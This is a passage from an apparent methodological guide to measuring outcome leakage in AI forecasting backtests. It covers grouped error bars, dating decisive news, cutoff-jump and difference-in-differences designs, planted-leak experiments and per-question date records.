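If scores vary equally on all questions, this gives 100² / (100 + 0.9 × 18 × 17) ≈ 27 independent questions for the whole test. The 82 unrelated questions alone would have counted for 82, so adding the strike markets made the average much less precise.

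The evaluator can fix this by averaging the 18 scores first and counting the result as one question, which gives an effective sample size of about 83. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average falls from 0.048 to 0.027. An evaluator who treated all 100 questions as unrelated would have reported 0.025.

Keeping one market per event also works, but the choice of market affects the score. A week before the strike, the contracts for 28 February and 31 December traded at 0.20 and 0.75, which gives the crowd Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.06 for the same event. The evaluator should set the rule for choosing a market before seeing any scores. An evaluator who picks the most heavily traded contract, as Fan and colleagues do, should count only trading up to the as-of date, since later volume may depend on what happened.

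Averaging the markets or picking one loses some information, because the different deadlines test whether a forecaster can judge timing. Fan and colleagues found 72 events with markets for at least two deadlines still trading one day ahead. The median price was 0.43 for the nearest deadline and 0.72 for the farthest. They recommend reading the prices for all the deadlines together as one forecast of the event's date.

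Markets can also depend on each other because only one of them can resolve Yes, as when each candidate in an election has a separate market. Forecast-Dojo combines such markets into a single event with several possible outcomes. CruxBench removes near-duplicates that differ only in deadline or threshold.

### How wide should a group be?

Separate events can also be related, as when a strike leads to retaliation and then a ceasefire. Fan and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error using wider groups, sorting 338 sets of deadlines into 45 "storylines", such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran.

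An evaluator can calculate a margin of error that respects the groups, called a clustered interval, as follows:

1. Assign every question to a group.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original test. The same group can come up more than once, and each brings all its questions.
3. Calculate the result on this new set, such as the difference between two systems' average scores.
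4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In Fan and colleagues' data, market prices improved on a simple reference forecast of timing by 9%, but the interval runs from −7% to 26%. The 12,573 daily observations came from only 45 storylines, which were too few to establish whether market prices were better than the reference forecast.

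Zhang and Stadie instead group questions by source and month. This puts all 18 strike markets together, because they resolved on the same platform on the same day. But a Metaculus question about the same strike would fall into a different group, and questions about a three-month war would be split across three groups. If related questions are often separated like this, the intervals come out too narrow.

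Anthropic also recommends clustered standard errors for evaluations with groups of closely related questions, but these become less reliable when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are far too small on small benchmarks. A thousand questions about 20 storylines may have much the same problem. Repeating the analysis without each large group in turn shows whether the result depends on one of them.

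Some events affect more questions than any grouping rule is likely to catch. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which influenced the answers to many questions from that period. If the answers to 50 questions all follow from an election with even odds, a forecaster who answers 0.5 to each question scores 0.25. A forecaster who treats one party's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The second forecaster's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but that forecaster still beats the first one half the time.

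Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble like this, since the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But if a benchmark compares many systems, one that happens to favor the outcome that occurs may still come first. They recommend testing on several separate periods, so that one election cannot decide the ranking.

### News that settles a question before its date

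The interest-rate cut of September 1992 also shows how an earlier announcement can answer a later question. If a backtest included a question at 11:00 about whether the Federal Reserve would cut rates that day, the official answer would not come for another half hour, but the employment report had already made the cut obvious.

Elections can produce longer delays. Say two candidates are running in November and one withdraws on 20 May, too late for their party to name a replacement. The question is whether the other candidate will win. The table compares the results of checking against the election date and against the withdrawal date.

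| Model's knowledge ends | As-of date | Check against the election | Check against the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 1 May | Passes | Passes |
| 30 June | 1 May | Meets the weak condition | Leakage, because the model may know of the withdrawal |
| 30 June | 10 July | Passes | No leakage, but almost nothing left to forecast |

In the second row, the leak can distort the comparison almost as much as leaking the election result would. If the crowd forecast on 1 May was 0.55 and the model answers 0.98, the crowd scores 0.2025 and the model 0.0004. The model's lead of 0.20 comes from one news story about the withdrawal.

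Zhang and Stadie call such outcomes "quasi-resolved", giving as examples an election with decisive polls and a lawsuit after closing arguments. They treat what a model learned about these outcomes before its cutoff as legitimate knowledge, because the outcome had not yet happened. In a backtest, that knowledge is still leakage if the decisive news came after the as-of date.

Quasi-resolved outcomes can also hide leakage. They raise a model's scores on questions that resolve just after its cutoff, so its scores drop less there than they would from the loss of remembered outcomes alone.

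The evaluator therefore needs to record the date of the decisive news as well as the first public report of the named event, and apply the gap to whichever is earlier:

as-of date + gap ≤ date of the decisive news

Market prices can help to find this date. The evaluator can look for the last time the price was between 0.1 and 0.9, then search for news from around then. If the price drifted out of that range without a clear cause, as it might after a series of polls, the evaluator can use the date it left the range. This rule keeps surprising outcomes in the test. The 28 February contract was at 0.07 the day before the strike on Iran, but its price had to rise through that range when the strike happened, so the rule dates the decisive news to the strike.

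Without a market, someone has to search for news about each person and organisation in the question, such as withdrawals, deaths, cancellations and court rulings. A candidate's withdrawal may also settle whether a debate takes place and who wins a particular state, so these questions belong in one group even though they name different events.

### When the questions change near the cutoff

Evaluators often compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff to see whether it has memorized outcomes. This comparison, covered in the next section, requires among other things that the two sets of questions be similar, and a large shock can make them differ. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax-M3 both have cutoffs in January 2026, only weeks before the strike on Iran.

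The table shows how a change in topics alone can look like lost memory. In this made-up example, the model is equally good at each topic before and after its cutoff.

| Topic | Model's Brier score in both periods | Share of questions before the cutoff | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 0.40 | 5% | 25% |
| Everything else | 0.15 | 95% | 75% |
| Overall score | – | 0.1625 | 0.2125 |

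The model's average worsens by 0.05, but the difference disappears if the evaluator weights the later scores by the earlier shares of 5% and 95%.

Reweighting by topic does not help if the conflict questions themselves become harder. Comparing the model with the crowd corrects for some of this, but a shock also favors models that habitually give less extreme probabilities than the crowd. If such a model gives the strike a probability of 0.20 when the market gives it 0.07, and the strike happens, the model's squared error is 0.22 lower than the market's, even though the model had no extra information. A shock just before the cutoff could therefore make such a model appear to have been trained on the outcome.

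The share of Yes answers can have a similar effect. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open-weight model, one of them on documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. Because 83% of those outcomes were No, that copy also lowered its probabilities by nearly 0.10 on questions the documents did not cover. This barely worsened the Brier score on questions from before the artificial cutoff, where only 17–18% resolved Yes, but worsened it by 0.028 on later questions, where 35.5% did. Adding a new platform to a benchmark near a model's cutoff can change the share of Yes answers just as abruptly.

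Differences in forecast horizon, the time between the forecast and the answer, can also look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.4's backtest scores with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made live. In the 120 days on either side of the cutoff, GPT-5.4's relative performance dropped by 0.048 after the cutoff. But some of the live forecasts on later questions had shorter horizons, which made them easier, and the drop disappeared when the researchers balanced the horizons. The same adjustment did not remove a drop for GPT-5.5.

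To check for such changes, an evaluator can count the questions on each side of the cutoff by topic, source and horizon, and note the share of Yes answers in each group. The evaluator can then compare scores within each group and recalculate the averages with the same mix on both sides. Any source that appears on only one side has to be left out because there is nothing to compare it with. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, splits results by both training cutoff and type of event.

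The number of questions limits how finely they can be split into groups. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and some categories had only one to four. Splitting 300 questions by five topics, four sources, three horizons and two sides of the cutoff would leave an average of 2.5 in each group. Checking one characteristic at a time is more practical, with groups chosen before anyone sees the scores. Zhang and Stadie chose their range of horizons after noticing the imbalance, but they recorded the change before looking at the results it produced.

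The evaluator can also recalculate the comparison without the questions that the shock settled. If the difference disappears, it depended on one event. It could still be due to leakage, because memorized answers help most when the outcome was surprising. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, with 64 documents stating each outcome, the improvement from memorization was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Dropping a shock may remove the questions on which leakage would be easiest to see, so evaluators should report the result with and without those questions.

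## Does better accuracy before the cutoff prove leakage?

Evaluators usually check a backtest for memorized outcomes by comparing the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, since it can only have read about the earlier outcomes. A clearly better score on the earlier questions doesn't prove that the model remembered some of the answers, and equal scores don't prove that the test is clean.

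The main problem is recency, a model's legitimate advantage on events close to its cutoff. The training data of a model with a September cutoff includes a lot about the people, parties and prices in an October question. By the following summer, much of that information is out of date. The model's forecasts therefore get worse with time even if its training data contained none of the outcomes, and this decline looks just like a loss of memorized answers.

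### A gap where nothing should leak

Zhang and Stadie ran the check on questions where it should have shown no leakage. For each of five leading models, they kept only prediction-market and forecasting-platform questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. This left 332 to 767 questions per model. They split each set at its median resolution date and compared how far the model beat the crowd's Brier score in the earlier and later halves.

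Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. That is roughly twice the gap between the general public and top forecasters on ForecastBench. An auditor using the standard check would have flagged all four for leakage.

The exception was MiniMax-M3, whose questions cover the shortest period because it has the latest cutoff. The size of the gap depended on how much time the questions covered. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to questions from MiniMax-M3's period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

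This demonstration relies on the stated cutoffs, which can be too early. Zhang and Stadie argue that if one of them had been wrong, the shared period would still have contained leaked answers for that model, so its gap would not have collapsed along with the others. But that holds only if the extra training data reached into March 2026. If GPT-5's data had run a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, its gap would have vanished in the shared period too. However, wrong dates could explain the whole result only if three developers had stated cutoffs that were too early for four models. A gradual change in the questions may also have contributed to the result, but a check that gives a false sign of leakage for that reason is no more useful.

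### Why more questions do not help

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.18 on questions from before its cutoff. Two unknown quantities produce that number:

measured score = honest score − inflation

The honest score is the Brier score the model would have got using only legitimate information, and the inflation is how much leakage lowered that score. An observed score of 0.18 is consistent with an honest score of 0.18 and no inflation, or with an honest score of 0.30 and an inflation of 0.12. Since a Brier score cannot exceed 1, the inflation can be anything from 0 to 0.82.

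Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot narrow this range. Scores from after the cutoff don't help, because recency could make the score without leakage differ between the two periods by any amount. Using ten times as many questions would make the 0.18 more precise but would not narrow the range.

The upper end is absurd in practice, since an honest score of 1 means being certain and wrong every time. An evaluator might reasonably assume that the model's honest score would be no worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question. The inflation would then lie between 0 and 0.07, a much narrower range that depends entirely on that assumption.

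### Equal scores can hide a leak

Leakage can also cancel out a real difference in difficulty. Suppose the earlier questions are harder, so that without leakage the model would score 0.23 on them and 0.20 on the later ones. If leakage improves the earlier score from 0.23 to 0.20, the two scores match and comparing them doesn't reveal the leakage.

Researchers still treat similar results before and after the cutoff as evidence against leakage. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tests whether AI systems can propose astronomy research questions that later work answers. Later work answered 14.7% of one system's proposals from before the training cutoff and 16.0% of those from after it, and the paper concludes that memorized results did not explain the system's performance. The paper has separate evidence for this, but the comparison is weak because, with 150 proposals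 before the cutoff and 50 after, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The paper does not conclude from this that the benchmark is free of leakage, because the two periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

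How the questions are written can also make the drop disappear. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, but they did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. Having a language model reword programming problems without changing the solutions also removed a decline that earlier researchers had reported.

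The rewording may have made the memorized answers harder for the models to retrieve, so that the later test had less leakage, or the leakage may have remained while something else offset it. We can't tell which happened from a flat profile. This matters for forecasting because language models write the questions for many benchmarks.

### What a partial leak is worth

A model rarely remembers an outcome perfectly. It may have absorbed only that negotiations were going well in the week before a deal. Zhang and Stadie describe such a leak as a pull on the forecast, which moves it a fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome:

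forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

The effect on the Brier score follows in three steps. Let *b₀* be the honest Brier score on the question.

1. Subtracting the outcome from both sides shows that the remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error.
2. Squaring it gives a Brier score of (1 − *w*)²*b₀*.
3. The inflation is the difference from the honest score: *b₀* − (1 − *w*)²*b₀* = *b₀w*(2 − *w*).

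The table applies this to an event that happens and to which the model would honestly have given a probability of 0.4.

| Share of the leak absorbed (*w*) | Forecast | Brier score | Inflation | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.176 | 0.184 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.360 | 100% |

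When forecasts are scored by squared error, leakage that moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome yields three quarters of the possible gain, because halving an error reduces its square to a quarter. On a test that only counts right answers, a model that remembers half of the answers it would otherwise have missed gets half of the possible gain.

The formula also shows why leaks matter most for surprising outcomes. If a model without the leak would have given the American strike on Iran the market's probability of 0.07, a leak that moved its forecast halfway to 1 would improve its score by 0.65. For an event the model already gave a probability of 0.95, the same halfway move would improve its score by only 0.002. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage improved a model's scores.

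All of this holds only if the leaked information favors the actual outcome. If the model remembers a confident prediction that turned out wrong, its score gets worse.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Scores alone cannot separate leakage from recency, but one way to do so is to use the exact cutoff date as well. The effect of recency fades gradually, since a model has almost as much background information about the week after its cutoff as about the week before. Memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there is a sign of leakage. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

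Suppose a model would score 0.20 without leakage on questions just before and just after its cutoff, and leakage lowers its score on the earlier questions to 0.14. The score then jumps by 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 at the cutoff.

The design assumes that the cutoff date is correct, that nothing leaks after it, and that the score without leakage would be continuous at that date. A war that breaks out in the same month violates the third assumption, because the questions change abruptly.

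Even then, the jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, where training data are sparse. A model may have memorized much more about events a year earlier. Estimating the inflation over the whole earlier period requires guessing how the score without leakage would have continued backwards in time. Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, and for one version of GPT-4o the correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve they fitted and how much data they used. They gave up on producing a single corrected score for those data.

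### Subtracting a clean model's change

The other option is a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. It cannot have memorized an outcome, so any change in its score must have other causes. If those causes affect both models equally, the difference between the two changes is the leakage. This is a difference-in-differences design. In an invented example:

| | Earlier questions | Later questions | Change |
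|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Clean model | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The leakage is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, and the first model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

The clean model used as a control may be better or worse overall than the tested model, since the calculation uses only the change in its score between the earlier and later questions. But the method assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would change similarly over time. Nobody can fully verify this, because the tested model's score without leakage on the earlier questions is unknown. A control that is too weak shows little of the ordinary decline in performance over time, so that decline in the tested model looks like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tested Qwen3.5 against GPT-5, they estimated a leakage of 0.020. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, the estimate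 rose to 0.055. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but an evaluator who chose the control after seeing the results could pick the preferred answer. Zhang and Stadie had chosen GPT-5 beforehand, by comparing how the candidates behaved on later questions.

### Planting a leak

Zhang and Stadie then tested the methods on a leak they had created, using the two copies of an open-weight model from the previous section. They trained both copies on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of words) of text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions. They removed the outcomes from one copy's documents, so that it was trained on the same background information but none of the answers.

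There were 988 questions, all ones on which the original model was not already confidently right. For each, the researchers chose at random whether to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The inflation, measured as the difference between the two copies' Brier scores, rose at every step:

- With no document about the question, it was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero.
- A single document was worth about 0.01, and 16 were worth about 0.04.
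- With 64 documents, it reached 0.063.

A single article that reports the outcome can improve the score on its question by almost half the gap between the general public's score and that of top forecasters. The partial-leak formula predicted this score inflation fairly well except on the hardest fifth of the questions, where the leaked answer influenced the model less than the formula assumed.

The jump design also detected the leak. At the artificial cutoff, the score of the copy with the answers jumped by 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. At a date 120 days earlier, where no jump was expected, the change was −0.014.

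But the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, less than half the jump. About 0.025 of the jump came from memorized answers. Another 0.015 came from a tendency to answer No, which the copy had learned from its documents and which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse. The clean copy also showed the remaining 0.012. A jump in a real model may likewise include harm to the later forecasts, so an evaluator should not simply add the jump to the earlier score as a correction.

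In one case, the ordinary check would have given the right result for both copies. The gap was 0.053 for the copy with the answers and 0.001 for the other, although the other had also gained recent knowledge. But an evaluator without a second copy cannot tell when the check is right.

### What the designs found in released models

Zhang and Stadie had an unusually good control for GPT-5.5, because ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted live. GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had answered many of the test questions before anyone knew the outcomes. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 those questions afterwards and looked at how its lead over the two older models changed around GPT-5.5's stated cutoff of 1 December 2025.

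The lead fell by 0.078, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The comparison used 60 questions from the 90 days before the cutoff and 339 from the 90 days after. Windows of 60 and 120 days gave drops of 0.087 and 0.061.

The researchers also measured jumps at dates where there was no cutoff. One of these, on 1 April 2026, was 0.030 and statistically significant, although nothing can have leaked there. Significance alone is therefore weak evidence with this method. The largest of these false jumps was 0.048, which is below even the lower end of the interval for GPT-5.5, and this is more convincing evidence. The researchers treat the GPT-5.5 result as a sign of leakage at the boundary and do not present it as a measure of how inflated the model's scores are in general.

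Their other comparisons showed no significant leakage. The last column gives the size of leak that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Design | Model | Estimated leakage | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the model's cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Change compared with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
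| | Kimi-K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

This jump test used two models from other developers as controls, including GPT-5.5. Their cutoffs are in January 2026, so they may have memorized the same outcomes. If they did, subtracting their scores would remove part of the leak from the result.

The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly below zero. Memorized answers should not make a model worse, so GPT-5 was probably a poor match for them. The estimate for Qwen3.5 could also miss leakage. Its developer gives only the year 2026 as its cutoff, so the researchers compared questions from before and after July 2025. The model may have memorized answers from both periods, and leaks of equal size would cancel out.

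Every number in the last column is larger than the 0.025 gap between the general public and the top forecasters, so these tests could have missed a leak big enough to change a ranking.

The jump design has also detected leaks in released models on programming problems, which are dated by the contest they came from. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 percentage points relative to newer models at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested.

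### How wrong dates hide a leak

All these comparisons sort questions into "before" and "after", so they depend on the dates from the earlier sections. Take the model with an honest score of 0.20 and a leaked score of 0.14, and suppose that 30% of the "after" questions in fact had public answers before the cutoff. The model has memorized those too, so the average after the cutoff is

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.182

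If 30% of the questions placed after the cutoff actually belong before it, a true jump of 0.06 shrinks to 0.042. For any misplaced share *f*, the measured jump is (1 − *f*) times the true one, so the smallest leak the test can detect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). With 30% misplaced, a test that could detect a jump of 0.053 with perfect dates can detect only true jumps of at least 0.053/0.7 ≈ 0.076.

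If questions are spread evenly over the 90 days after the cutoff, their dates would have to be 27 days late to misplace 30% of them. A disputed Polymarket resolution takes four to six days, so disputes alone would misplace at most about 7%. The share can be larger if news settles questions weeks before their formal dates, or if the stated cutoff is a month too early.

When Zhang and Stadie deliberately moved GPT-5.5's cutoff 30 days later, the jump fell from 0.078 to 0.037. At 60 days later it was 0.005, which would have made the model look free of leakage, because only about a tenth of the questions in the "before" group still came from before the real cutoff. Both figures are close to what one would expect from a single cutoff on 1 December, which is some evidence that OpenAI's date is right.

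### Asking for the outcome with nothing but a date

Another approach is to test the model's memory directly. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can also answer "unknown". The prompt contains no news, so the model has nothing to reason from.

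They read off the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer and define

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means that the model gives a definite answer, and a value near 0 means that it responds that it doesn't know. In an extreme case, given only Kodak's name and the date 29 July 2020, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The day before, Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and on the 29th its shares rose by as much as 318%.

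A model can commit to an answer without knowing it, and Qian and colleagues found that this one claims to know many economic facts that it gets wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether its answers predicted real returns. They did so only in the half of the sample with the higher propensity. After the model's cutoff of December 2023, the propensity never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries. Training the model to decline questions about later dates may explain part of that drop, but it can't explain the successful recall before the cutoff.

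The next step is to find out whether this memory affects forecasts. Gao and colleagues had the model judge 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares, and then tested whether its judgement predicted the next day's return better where its propensity was high. The estimated extra return per step of the judgement, in percentage points, was

0.141 + 0.162 × lookahead propensity

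The value of the judgement was therefore 0.141 when the model reported no knowledge of the day, and 0.303 when it reported full confidence in the outcome. A second test, on companies' investment spending, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Leakage would produce this pattern, but there is also an innocent explanation. The propensity was highest in 2020, when share prices swung wildly. If the share prices of well-covered companies on turbulent days react more strongly to news, a correct reading of the headline predicts a larger return on just those days, whether or not the model remembers what happened. Gao and colleagues point out that the link disappears after the cutoff, but the propensity varies so little there that the comparison would almost certainly miss a link if one existed.

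The test also shows only whether memory affects the forecasts, not by how much. We can't treat 0.141 as the model's performance without leakage and everything above it as leakage, because in 2024, when the model could not have known the outcomes, the figure for its judgement was 0.436. That is about twice the average before the cutoff, so the ordinary before-and-after check would have found no sign of leakage. *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) identifies the size of the effect as the open question.

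### Models that cannot know the answer

Random guessing is not a fair baseline for a date-only question. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models, including point-in-time models, whether the first official estimate put American economic growth above or below 2% in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter of strong growth than for one of weak growth. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. But a model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.64 over all quarters and 0.60 on those from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes could not have been in that text. Strong and weak quarters come in long runs, so a model that happens to lean towards "above" for certain years can score well without having memorised any outcomes.

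A better baseline is the score that models that cannot know the outcome get on the same questions. The researchers gave each year's documents and questions to a point-in-time model whose training had ended the year before. The baseline score was 0.48. Seven ordinary open-weight models from 2024 scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them were clearly better than the baseline even after a correction for seven comparisons.

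So most of the ordinary models have memorized something, though perhaps not much detail. Between quarters of the same year, they scored only 0.53 to 0.62, which is too close to guessing to show that they memorized individual quarters. They may have memorized only which years were good. It is also unclear how much of their lead comes from being larger. After the correction, none of the seven was clearly better than a small point-in-time model trained up to the end of 2024, whose training data could also have included the outcomes.

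The results of a second question show that guessing can be a very misleading baseline. The researchers gave the models the date of an interest-rate change and asked whether it was a rise or a cut. One set of point-in-time models scored 0.79 on 31 changes it could not have known about. The researchers could not explain this score and drew no conclusions from the question.

### Testing whether a model saw the text

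Membership tests estimate whether a particular document was in the training data, usually by measuring how predictable its wording is to the model. One of them, Min-K%, averages the model's log-probabilities for the least predictable words. If even those words were fairly predictable, this counts as evidence that the text was in the training data.

Arunkumar and colleagues could check this for OLMo-2 because its main training text is public and searchable. They searched it for exact passages from 416 Federal Reserve statements and minutes. They found 68% of the documents published up to 2021 and none published from 2023 onwards. The latest was from 2 November 2022, more than a year before the stated cutoff of December 2023.

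Min-K% distinguished documents found in the training text from the others with an AUC of 0.77, but it was mostly distinguishing short statements from minutes. The training text contained nearly all the statements and far fewer of the minutes. Among documents of the same kind and year, the AUC was 0.54, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A forecasting evaluator who compares news from before and after a cutoff has the same problem, since the two sets always differ in age.

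Searching the training data is much more reliable, but few developers publish theirs. A search for a particular document can also miss a paraphrase of it, and a model can learn the outcome from a different document.

### Why forecast accuracy had too little power

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to measure how much memory improved forecasts. Each model read the Federal Reserve's latest statement or minutes and rated, for instance, the risk of inflation. A statistical model combined these ratings with ordinary economic data to estimate growth in the current quarter. If memory helped, the estimates should have been more accurate with ratings from a model whose training data could include later events than with ratings from one whose data could not.

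The researchers first removed 28 copies of minutes from the raw files because they were dated 3 to 66 days before their publication. Those dates would have exposed even the point-in-time models to the minutes too early.

The typical error was between 0.9% higher and 3.4% lower with a model that could know the outcome. But the test could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. The 150 estimates covered only 50 different quarters, and the large swings of 2020 and 2021 dominated the errors. Leaving out 2021 eliminated all the apparent gains, while leaving out 2020 raised the largest to 7.7%. The statistical model was also poorly suited to growth, since it was no more accurate than the average of past growth rates.

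The smallest detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 50 quarters, the test can detect a reduction of 8.8%. Detecting a reduction of 3.4% would take about 50 × (8.8/3.4)² ≈ 335 quarters, or more than 80 years of data. Forecasting benchmarks can collect questions faster than that, but questions settled by the same event add little to the effective sample size.

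## What does a complete date check look like, and when is a live test better?

Comparing scores can miss leaks large enough to change a ranking, so evaluators have to rely mainly on checking dates. The full check uses three dates per question and takes the worst case for each:

- *M* is the latest possible end of the model's knowledge. This is the last moment of the stated cutoff plus a margin, or the release date of fixed weights if that comes sooner.
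- *R* is the date of the newest text that the search tool can return.
- *P* is the earliest possible time of the first public report, or of the decisive news if that came first.

The evaluator accepts a question only if

*M* < *P* and *R* < *P*

This is the weak condition, that the system has not seen the outcome, applied to uncertain dates. The strong condition, which any comparison with a crowd forecast requires, becomes

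*M* ≤ as-of date, *R* ≤ as-of date, and as-of date + gap ≤ *P*

### Four questions and a January cutoff

Suppose a developer gives a model's cutoff as January 2026 and releases the model in June. The evaluator reads the cutoff as the end of 31 January and adds a margin of 60 days, which leads to 1 April. The model may know anything published up to the end of that day. (The 60 days cover only the error in the cutoff, because *P* already allows for the error in the report's date.)

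Times in the table are in UTC, and each question has an archive that ends on its as-of date. For simplicity, the example leaves no gap for early leaks.

| Question | As-of date | First report, as recorded | Earliest possible report (*P*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 March | 27 March (formal resolution on 10 April) | 27 March | Reject |
| B | 10 March | "1 April", on a Tokyo news site | 31 March, 15:00 | Reject |
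| C | 15 March | 20 April | 20 April | Outcome unseen, but not comparable with a crowd forecast from 15 March |
| D | 5 April | 2 May | 2 May | Accept |

The answer to question A was public on 27 March, when the model might still have been in training. An evaluator who went by resolution times would still have accepted the question, because it resolved on 10 April, nine days after the bound.

Question B has a date, 1 April, but no hour. In Tokyo, which is nine hours ahead of UTC, that day began at 15:00 UTC on 31 March. B would fail in any time zone, because the model may have information from as late as the end of 1 April. The time zone would matter if the report were dated 2 April. That day began at 15:00 UTC on 1 April in Tokyo, which is too early, but at 04:00 UTC on 2 April in New York, which would pass.

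For question C, the model may have learned from 17 days of news that forecasters in the 15 March crowd had not seen. The evaluator can still use the question by moving the as-of date to 2 April, extending the archive to that date and using that day's crowd forecast.

Question D passes both tests, but only because the search tool is limited to the archive. With ordinary web search, *R* would be the day of the test and all four questions would fail.

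### Trying other margins

The choice of 60 days is partly a judgement, so the evaluator should repeat the check with other margins.

| Margin | Model's knowledge may run to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 31 January | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 30 days | 2 March | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 60 days | 1 April | Reject | Reject | Outcome unseen only | Accept |
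| 90 days | 1 May | Reject | Reject | Reject | Outcome unseen only |

With a 90-day margin, D's outcome still counts as unseen, but only by one day, so any doubt about the date of its first report would remove D from the test. Wider margins also shrink the test. If the outcome of one question became public each day from February through July, margins of 0, 30, 60 and 90 days would leave 181, 151, 121 and 91 questions.

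The model's score may get worse as the margin grows. This could be because leaked questions are dropping out or because the model's information is less recent. A stable score at least shows that the result does not depend heavily on the margin. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, varied the margin from 0 to 360 days for a Claude Opus model, and its Brier score stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. That 0.015 range is still more than half the gap between the general public and top forecasters on ForecastBench.

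The same study shows how a margin can fail when several models share it. It treats every market that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as "post-cutoff" for all its models, a boundary based on the earliest cutoff among the four Claude models. A shared boundary has to be based on the latest cutoff. The study's table lists a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its counts imply that 488 of that model's 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions (42%) had resolved by then.

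This mistake probably did not produce the study's main finding, that newer Claude models forecast no better than older ones, because leakage should have helped the newer ones. But Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.189 can't be treated as free of leakage.

The 30-day margin that Zhang and Stadie use runs to the resolution date, so a six-day dispute would cut it to 24 days.

### What to record for each question

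Other people can repeat the check only if the evaluator keeps the dates and the evidence for each date. The right-hand column shows what a record for question D might contain.

| Field | Entry for question D |
|---|---|
| Question | Saved copy of the wording and rules, with the deadline and its time zone |
| Group | Other questions that the same event would settle |
| As-of date | 5 April 2026, end of day, UTC |
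| First public report | 2 May 2026, with a link, the decisive sentence and the original time zone |
| Earliest possible report | 2 May 2026, 00:00 UTC, because the source gives no hour |
| Earlier decisive news | None found, with a list of the searches made |
| Resolution time | 4 May 2026, 14:00 UTC (not used in the check) |
| Crowd forecast | 0.35, read at 23:55 UTC on 5 April |
| Model | Exact version, stated cutoff and its source, release date, system prompt |
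| Search | Archive with access by capture date; newest document from 5 April |
| Forecast | Probability, and the time at which the model gave it |
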